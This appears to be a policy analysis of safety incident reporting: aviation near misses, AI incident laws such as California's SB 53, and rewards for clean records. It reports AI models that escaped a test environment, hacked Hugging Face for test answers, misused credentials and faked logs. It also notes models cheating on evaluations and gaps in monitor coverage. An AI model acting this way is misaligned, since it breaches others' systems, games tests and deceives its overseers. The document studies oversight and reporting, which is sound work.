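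Computers recorded far more close encounters than pilots reported:

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports through airline programs | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1.5 |
| Radar data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of airplanes | 5.6 |
| Cockpit collision warnings | Warnings that told pilots to maneuver | 15 |
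| FAA risk-detection system | Helicopters and airplanes within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The figures cover different periods and use different definitions, so dividing one by another does not give a reporting rate. Many of the 390 monthly encounters were probably routine, because controllers let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight. But pilots filed fewer than two reports a month, so anyone who estimated the danger only from those reports would have missed how often aircraft came close together.

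The largest figure is sometimes described as a count of voluntary reports. Soon after the crash, Homendy said that 15,214 close encounters had come from a voluntary reporting system (FlightGlobal, 2025). In later testimony, she attributed the monthly average of 390, which gives almost the same total over the same period, to the FAA's automatic system. The source matters because the FAA did not have to persuade pilots to report encounters that its system recorded automatically.

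The FAA still did little with the data. Its automatic system generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. Homendy says the reviewers focused more on whether people had followed the rules than on the risk. Before the accident, the FAA had not used its radar data to track how close aircraft came to each other near airports.

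After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers had proposed moving or eliminating that part of the helicopter route. Members of the group said FAA management never explained why it didn't adopt the idea. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark dangerous areas on helicopter charts, but the FAA refused because it used such markings for hazards on the ground.

The protected channels had largely worked for these hazards. Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable using ATSAP, and both they and pilots had described the problem. More immunity for people who filed reports would not have changed the helicopter route. According to Skores, a CNN reporter, the NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations.

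Fear and concern for reputation still kept people from sharing some information. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One air traffic specialist, who would not talk to investigators until she had retired, described several occasions when people had not made required reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* article on the board's final meeting, managers often discouraged reports "because it made the facility look bad," a reason to want a clean record that doesn't depend on a bonus.

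The Army had no developed system for collecting pilots' accounts of close calls. Its brigade safety manager said nobody had filed a report of a near midair collision. Army pilots may often have been unaware of these incidents, because a helicopter without collision-warning equipment could trigger a warning in an airliner without its own crew knowing. When another helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had triggered such warnings, it changed its procedures.

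As in 1974, one organization's information about a danger did not reach another that could have used it. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarizes 50 recommendations. In her testimony, Homendy says they include a public database of close encounters and a way to notify everyone involved in an encounter while the data still exist.

This case shows that an organization can have plenty of reports and still fail to recognize or fix a hazard. It cannot show how often reports go unheeded, because the controllers' warnings would have received much less attention if the FAA had moved the route in 2013 and prevented the collision.

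### Europe's mandatory reports and America's railroads

The European Union protects people who report safety problems and also makes some reports mandatory. Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain others to report listed types of serious occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their employer then generally has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. People can also report other hazards voluntarily.

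Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. EU countries must generally avoid bringing proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only through a report. Criminal law can still apply, however, so a pilot who fears prosecution may hesitate to report.

The regulation also requires organizations to analyze occurrences and follow up on safety problems. If they identify a risk, they must send the authorities preliminary results within 30 days and, in general, final results within three months. ASRS imposes no such deadlines on the airlines or the FAA. A deadline would have made it harder to leave a warning about the helicopter route in Washington unanswered, though it would not have guaranteed a safer route.

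A legal duty should increase reporting of incidents that people know about and might be caught hiding. It does less for incidents that nobody else noticed, because the authorities still depend on the person's willingness to come forward. The total number of European reports alone cannot show how well the combination works, because the total also depends on how many occurrences the law requires people to report.

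Other industries have copied ASRS more directly. In 2000, according to Connell, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, signed an agreement with NASA to create a version for medical staff. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, began testing a confidential system for reporting close calls in 2007. Neither their employer nor the regulator could discipline railroad workers for certain mistakes they reported. An outside agency removed identifying details, and a team of workers, managers and regulators then examined the reports. Its members had some influence over the railroad and recommended changes, a role that ASRS analysts do not have.

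The regulator's midterm evaluation found that derailments fell at one test site. This is more informative than a rise in reports, because a derailment is much harder to hide than a close call. But the railroads volunteered for the test, and those willing to stop punishing workers for honest mistakes may also have been making other safety improvements. Derailments at a single site can also fall by chance. A stronger test would introduce the system at some rail yards before others, in random order, and compare their derailments.

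## The Hugging Face breach and AI incident reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report critical safety incidents. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing hacked another company. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack.

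The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by an AI agent, a program that carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement. It found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. At the time, it did not know which model the attacker had used.

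Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had escaped from a restricted environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

The table follows the fuller timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which appeared on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
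|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees early signs that an agent is getting around its restrictions |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but does not recognize the wider problem |
| July 11–12 | The models break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
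| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its own involvement |

### The victim disclosed first

Hugging Face published its account of the breach before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI's announcement therefore can't show what a developer would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

OpenAI's announcement was not entirely forced, though. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework, so OpenAI could have stayed quiet and hoped that nobody would trace the attack. On July 28 it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It could probably have kept some of this quiet, so the July 28 disclosure is better evidence of its willingness to disclose than the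 first announcement.

Before July 19, OpenAI's main problem was poor detection, a low d in the identity R = N × d × r. Its alert came eight days after the models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Until OpenAI noticed the attack, neither a promise of immunity nor a heavy fine for concealment could have led it to report.

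The signs in late May are harder to classify. Someone at OpenAI saw part of the problem, but the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not understand its significance. Similarly, hospital staff often fail to report harm because they don't recognize it as something to report.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The text of California's law, SB 53, is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation. It lists four categories:

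- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

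A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

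The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft under the first category only if someone was hurt or killed as a result. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, and the known losses were far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply.

### Testing the breach against the fourth category

Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the fourth category in July, soon after OpenAI's announcement.

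They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

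The second element excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit. At the time, OpenAI was testing whether the models could exploit software in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to make the models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so they considered this element arguably met. The signs in May strengthen that view because they predate the July tests.

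They expected the last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties. Most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the worst harm it could do, so a greater ability to hack may not be enough.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that two of the law's three routes to catastrophe are a cyberattack without human oversight and escape from the developer's control, and the models did both. The legal test is whether the incident demonstrates increased risk, even if it didn't come close to killing anyone. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. A court could treat that as support for the argument, but it would still have to decide how much added risk is material.

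California officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. He testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so he did not have the evidence about faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

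Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or how much more dangerous the model has become. Under the fourth category, the developer needs those answers to know whether it must report, even though governments want reports partly to help them find the answers.

SB 53 has no quick way to correct this. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't require the same for the definition of a critical safety incident.

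### Deadlines and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
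| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that |

The New York deadlines and penalties come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its obligations begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its most distinctive feature is a mandatory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might find incidents that a developer missed or hid.

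California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21, sooner than either state's usual deadline would have required. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the long delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened.

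California's penalties are small for the companies that face them. SB 53 fines only large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. It requires reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though it encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

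The European Union imposes a broader reporting duty and much larger fines. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's.

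The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, that treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a first report due within five days. The Hugging Face breach fits that category better than any of California's four. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, and an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had a duty to report in the EU either.

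### Confidential reports and a missing count

A report to California needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statements included much more. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders still had in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A report could have met SB 53's requirements without answering any of these questions.

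The public cannot read the reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news site, describes this as one of SB 53's limits on public visibility. The Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are confidential, like pilots' reports to NASA, but SB 53 does not bar their use against the companies that file them.

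California does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. The state's page for submitting them, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not give one. The first annual summary, which will contain only anonymized, combined information, is not due until 2027.

Even a count of zero could mean that no incident met the threshold, that developers failed to detect the ones that did, or that they did not report them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report violations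 or serious dangers, and it lets the public submit incident reports.

### What developers gain by saying less

These laws give developers reasons to search less for incidents and to disclose fewer of them, even though the laws don't pay anyone for a clean record.

The laws don't cover most near misses. If OpenAI's models had broken into a hospital's network and left before anyone got hurt, the three categories that require harm would not have applied. Yet a government would often learn most from reports of near misses, since it will probably hear about a disaster that kills 50 people whether or not the developer files a report.

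Developers that volunteer details may also attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to explain how its models had escaped. The August hearing followed, then demands from members of Congress and an investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Arnold and Llerena expect this imbalance in scrutiny to last as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary.

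But despite the scrutiny, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They may have wanted to warn others or expected someone to find out anyway. Admitting an incident also probably harms the second or third company less than the first.

Not every incident was disclosed voluntarily. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents took over a German website. Developers' practices also differed before the breach. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described formal incident response plans at OpenAI but found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

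The hiding condition shows how much confidentiality matters. Suppose publicity about an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost sales and delayed releases, and the fine for not reporting it is $1 million. If reports were public, reporting would cost $10 million for certain, while silence would cost $11 million only if someone else discovered the incident. Silence would then have the lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery was above 91 percent.

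If the report stays confidential and costs only $500,000 in staff time and follow-up questions, the developer is better off reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above about 5 percent. By comparison, tripling the fine to $3 million would lower the 91 percent threshold only to 77 percent. But a developer can't be sure that its report will stay confidential, because California may pass it to other officials. It may also doubt that a court would find the incident reportable. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that a court would, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is only $250,000, even if discovery is certain.

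Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to share information only when it assesses a risk, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer assessments or make them less rigorous. Arlen found the same incentive for companies that monitor their employees.

SB 53 is partly open to this criticism. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses such risks, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. But the developer writes the framework, so if it promises fewer assessments, it has less to summarize and fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking. A vague framework would invite public criticism, which may discourage developers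 from promising too little.

### Investigations and proposed changes

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

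The proposal addresses the main failure in July because the monitoring it requires would increase d. It would also cover some near misses, since the conduct only has to be capable of compromising someone else's information. But it might not cover a model that escaped its restrictions and stayed inside its developer's network. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support the proposal. It was already adding this kind of monitoring after the breach, and a legal duty would make its competitors pay for it too.

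Outside investigators learned a lot about the breach, but they had agreed with OpenAI to limit what they examined. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the models' behavior from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the two groups agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore much better evidence about the models than about OpenAI's decisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

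A government investigation could go further, because subpoenas can get information from companies that would never volunteer it. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, among other subjects. But subpoenas also increase the risk that a company's own records will be used against it, and in Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, that risk can make monitoring unattractive. A clear duty to monitor would make it harder for companies to respond by keeping fewer records.

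On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

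On November 10 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer on how to put SB 53 into practice. It calls the law a critical first step but says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats sorting that information as a design problem the state should solve early. Some of the report's contributors have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic or the state office that receives the incident reports.

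Eight days later, Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes independent testing throughout a model's development and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. It refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If a reporting law missed most of those incidents, the state would learn little from it about how often models escape.

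None of these recommendations is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting." How much such reporting would cover depends on how the bills define an incident.

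### Objections to broader duties

Companies object to the cost of following different rules in different places. In a letter to Newsom before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. The shared definition in the three state laws lets a company assess an incident once, but it may still have to file several reports on different deadlines. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, but companies can't yet benefit much from that because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

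Broader reporting duties could also produce more reports than anyone can use. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks." Suppose a developer runs a million tests a month and a model tries to cheat in one out of every 200. If the law required a report on each attempt, the developer would file 5,000 a month. Reviewing that one company's reports at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours a month, the work of about eight full-time staff. Most of the reports would describe harmless shortcuts, and officials could easily miss a serious one. The FAA had far more data on close encounters near Washington than it acted on.

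A badly timed report can also do harm. Engineers may have to stop containing an attack to write to a regulator, and a leaked report could reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. California's legislature gave a similar reason for keeping reports out of public records.

These objections are stronger against some broader duties than others. A one-page notice that a model has broken into another company's systems takes little work compared with the investigation the developer has to do anyway. Thousands of reports on failed attempts to cheat would take a lot of work and be mostly useless, but a quarterly count with a few examples might still reveal a trend. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar division. They would require brief reports on a wide range of unexpected or dangerous events, require detailed reports only for a narrower range, and let companies combine and anonymize some information.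 For an event like the Hugging Face breach, a developer could send a short notice at once and the details after it had contained the problem.

They also want agencies to be able to adjust the rules as some incidents become familiar and new ones appear. New York may be able to do this first. Its regulator can consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The regulator could start by requiring notice whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems, even if no one can show that the model was deceptive.

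## Paying AI developers for incident-free records

No tax credit, insurance discount, government contract or executive bonus appears to depend on an AI developer having few recorded incidents. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for such a reward, although a little-noticed bill or procurement rule could contain something similar. Predictions about its effects must therefore rely on evidence from other industries and on what is known about how AI incidents come to light.

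Most proposals to reward developers for safety would pay for what they spend or do. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give a 25 percent tax credit to companies that spend more on AI safety and security research than they did the year before, if they also publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would not depend on how many incidents a company had. The group pushed for Congress to include it in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

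*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, comes closest to proposing a clean-record reward. It recommends tax credits for safety research that would be taken back from unsafe developers. Narotzki, a tax scholar, explains in a review of the proposal that a company would have to repay the benefits if its AI systems later caused significant safety failures. If a company's own report could trigger repayment, the company would have the same reason to keep quiet as a worker who would lose a safety bonus by reporting an incident.

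*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) also suggests giving developers that demonstrate "safety leadership" priority in federal procurement and faster security clearances. The effect would depend on how officials measured leadership. As evidence that official recognition works, Arbel cites injury rates about 50 percent below industry averages at sites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. But OSHA admits employers to those programs partly because they already record few injuries, so the low rates do not show that membership made anyone safer. If officials chose AI developers by their incident counts, they would select some that had low counts only because they left incidents unreported, and could then cite those counts as proof that the program worked.

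Insurers could offer AI developers a no-claims bonus, but they have little data to base one on. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that systematic claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose an AI insurance market with discounts for effective safeguards and good test results, but none for claim-free years. They cite nuclear insurers, whose premiums vary by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers, who take up to 25 percent off for excellent security. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the plan. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several policies already on sale, including AIUC's $50 million liability policy, which the company ties to an audit.

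Insurers could still end up rewarding clean records. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask for a company's incident logs and near-miss procedures. An underwriter who treated a long log as a sign of danger would charge more to a company that records many incidents because it monitors its systems well.

Few companies link executive pay to AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a review of 2026 proxy statements, which disclose executive pay, from about 2,500 public companies. Only 58 companies had included AI in executive incentives, and about seven of those used an explicit AI measure. The examples in *AI as a Performance Metric*, from the same forum, concern developing and adopting AI, such as a generative AI goal at the technology company Cognizant. A research manager's bonus for an incident-free year would not normally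 appear in proxy statements.

Customers may already be rewarding AI developers for clean records by paying higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI provider's model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety. But if they judge safety by the incidents they hear about, the provider can also charge more by keeping incidents quiet.

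### Misuse

People who use a model to write malware or plan a fraud have no reason to report it. The developer can search their conversations for signs of misuse, but few other people see them. A victim may not know that the criminal used AI, let alone whose model it was. Even Hugging Face, with security staff and records of the attack, did not know which model had broken into its systems.

Police sometimes discover that an AI system assisted a serious crime when they investigate it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam and plans for attacks with explosives among such crimes. A failed attempt to get an AI system's help with a weapon would probably leave no trace outside the developer's logs.

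A clean-record reward would probably affect misuse mainly by reducing detection, because a developer can look for less misuse without lying. It could search fewer conversations, delete them sooner or require stronger signs of misuse before a person reviews an account. It could describe each change as protecting users' privacy, and sometimes that would be true. Recorded misuse would fall, while criminals would be less likely to lose their accounts.

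The effect would also depend on what counted as an incident. If every attempt at misuse counted, a developer with millions of users would never have a clean year, so the reward would change nothing. If only misuse that caused serious harm counted, the developer would have to find out what people did after they stopped using its model. This is difficult even without the reward, which would give the developer a reason not to try.

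### Near misses in internal testing

When a model tries to escape from a test environment and fails, perhaps only a monitoring program will detect the attempt and only a few employees will know about it. Developers miss some of these events even when they have no bonus to protect. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the test runs behind two of its disclosed cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents.

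Partial monitoring can still catch behavior that a model repeats. If a monitor checks a random 20 percent of samples and always recognizes an escape attempt, it has an 89 percent chance of catching a model that makes ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). If the developer checks only 5 percent, the chance falls to 40 percent. The change would reduce computing costs, and few people outside the company would notice it.

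Near misses are valuable partly because they are much more common than incidents that cause major harm, so they give an industry more to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

Developers would probably hide near misses most often when outsiders were unlikely to discover them. If outsiders had a 1 percent chance of discovering a hidden near miss, the payer would have to set a penalty of 100 times the reward to remove the gain from hiding it. A developer could also run fewer tests for dangerous behavior, which would leave it with fewer failures to report.

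Outsiders occasionally find traces of internal tests that went wrong. *Deviant Machines* reports that a dataset compiled by Transluce, an AI research organization, moved the date of the earliest known agent activity of this kind from May 2026 to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. But a model leaves such traces only if it reaches outside systems, and the containment measures that developers most need to learn about are often the ones that nearly failed.

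Employees are the other source of independent discovery. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden near miss. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is 18 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the combined chance would rise to 64 percent. A company that had to repay double its reward if caught would then lose money on average by hiding the near miss. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

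Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and writes as their advocate, but employees who see colleagues fired may well become less willing to speak up, whatever the reason for the firings. Whistleblowers also can't reveal an event that nobody noticed, though they could reveal that managers had cut monitoring to protect a bonus if the law protected people who reported that.

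### Failures in public use

Users can see when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes a company's files, and outside researchers can test public models. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,200 incidents in one public collection, the AI Incident Database, in October 2025. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it misses many minor events.

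Developers would still learn of many failures first. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product complained to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and to a government agency 10 percent. A chatbot's service provider is often its developer, which could decide which complaints counted as incidents and could make its complaint form hard to find. The EU's voluntary code of practice discourages this. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it must let users and other outsiders report incidents through clear channels, and must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases themselves.

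A clean-record reward would be most likely to actually prevent failures here, at least severe ones. A developer could not count on thousands of users to stay silent, so it might have to make the product safer to earn the money. It could also dispute whether its model had caused the harm, pay victims in return for confidentiality, or use its terms of service to discourage researchers from testing the model.

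A government would have to hold back the money or be able to recover it, because public incidents can take months to surface. Abraham and colleagues give an average reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars. With a delay that long, many incidents from the second half of a year would come to light only after the year had ended.

The number of public failures also depends on how many people use a model. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could use California's figures on miles driven to calculate a rate. Chatbot use has no obvious equivalent to miles driven, so a reward for a low count could favor a developer with few customers over a safer one with many.

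### A $50 million credit

Suppose a government gives a developer a $50 million tax credit for each year without a reportable incident. If the developer reports an incident, it gets no credit for that year. If it hides one and someone else reveals it, it must pay $100 million, which includes returning the credit.

If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, which might be realistic for misuse, hiding the incident gains the developer an average of $40 million (50 − 0.1 × 100). If the chance is 90 percent, as it might be for a failure that many users saw, hiding it loses an average of $40 million. The developer breaks even at 50 percent.

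If an outsider reveals an incident that the developer never noticed, the developer has to return only the $50 million. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the developer keeps an average of $45 million, which is more than it would have made by finding and hiding the incident. If the chance is 90 percent, it still keeps an average of $5 million.

A developer can choose how closely to monitor its models, though it cannot choose to miss a particular incident. Suppose three reportable incidents occur in a year and the developer reports every one it finds. Good monitoring has an 80 percent chance of finding each incident, and poor monitoring has a 20 percent chance. Outsiders may also discover each one independently. The table shows how much of the $50 million the developer keeps on average, and what happens if it monitors well and prevents two of the three incidents.

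| Developer's choice | Outsiders discover 10% of incidents | Outsiders discover 90% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring, three incidents | $0.3 million | Almost nothing |
| Poor monitoring, three incidents | $18.7 million | $0.03 million |
| Good monitoring, one incident | $9 million | $1 million |

When outsiders discover few incidents, the developer earns about twice as much by cutting its monitoring as by preventing two thirds of its incidents. Cutting monitoring is also cheaper. It might double the number of incidents to six, because monitoring prevents some harm, but the developer would still keep $7 million on average. When outsiders discover most incidents, prevention pays better than cutting monitoring, though the developer has to prevent nearly all incidents to earn much.

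A developer could also find an incident and argue that it was not reportable, much as KFM had an explanation for every injury missing from its log. With $50 million at stake, it could afford excellent lawyers to make that argument. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, under unclear federal rules on disclosing safety defects, denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same problems that regulators had identified.

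Companies have used precise exemptions in the same way. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies relied on this even when the thieves had taken the key. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that consumers made 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches in states that closed the loophole. Definitions of AI incidents leave much open to dispute. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that EU lawmakers did not adapt their definition of a serious incident when they added rules for AI models.

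### Rewarding developers that look and report

Governments could instead reward developers for finding and reporting incidents. The table compares a clean-record credit with four alternatives, for one incident that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering. Three of the five options are credits worth $50 million each, and a developer caught hiding the incident must repay $100 million. For the audited credit, the table assumes an 80 percent chance that auditors notice poor monitoring and refuse to pay. The other two options are a payment of $1 million per report and immunity from a $10 million fine.

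| Arrangement | Developer reports the incident | Developer hides it | Developer never notices it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for a clean record | $0 | $40 million | $45 million |
| Credit that ignores incidents the developer found and reported itself | $50 million | $40 million | $45 million |
| Credit for a reporting system that passes an audit | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Payment for each valid report | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
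| Limited immunity for prompt reports | $0 | −$1 million | −$1 million |

Reporting is the developer's best choice under every arrangement except the clean-record credit. The comparison leaves out the cost of monitoring and any bad publicity, either of which could change the result.

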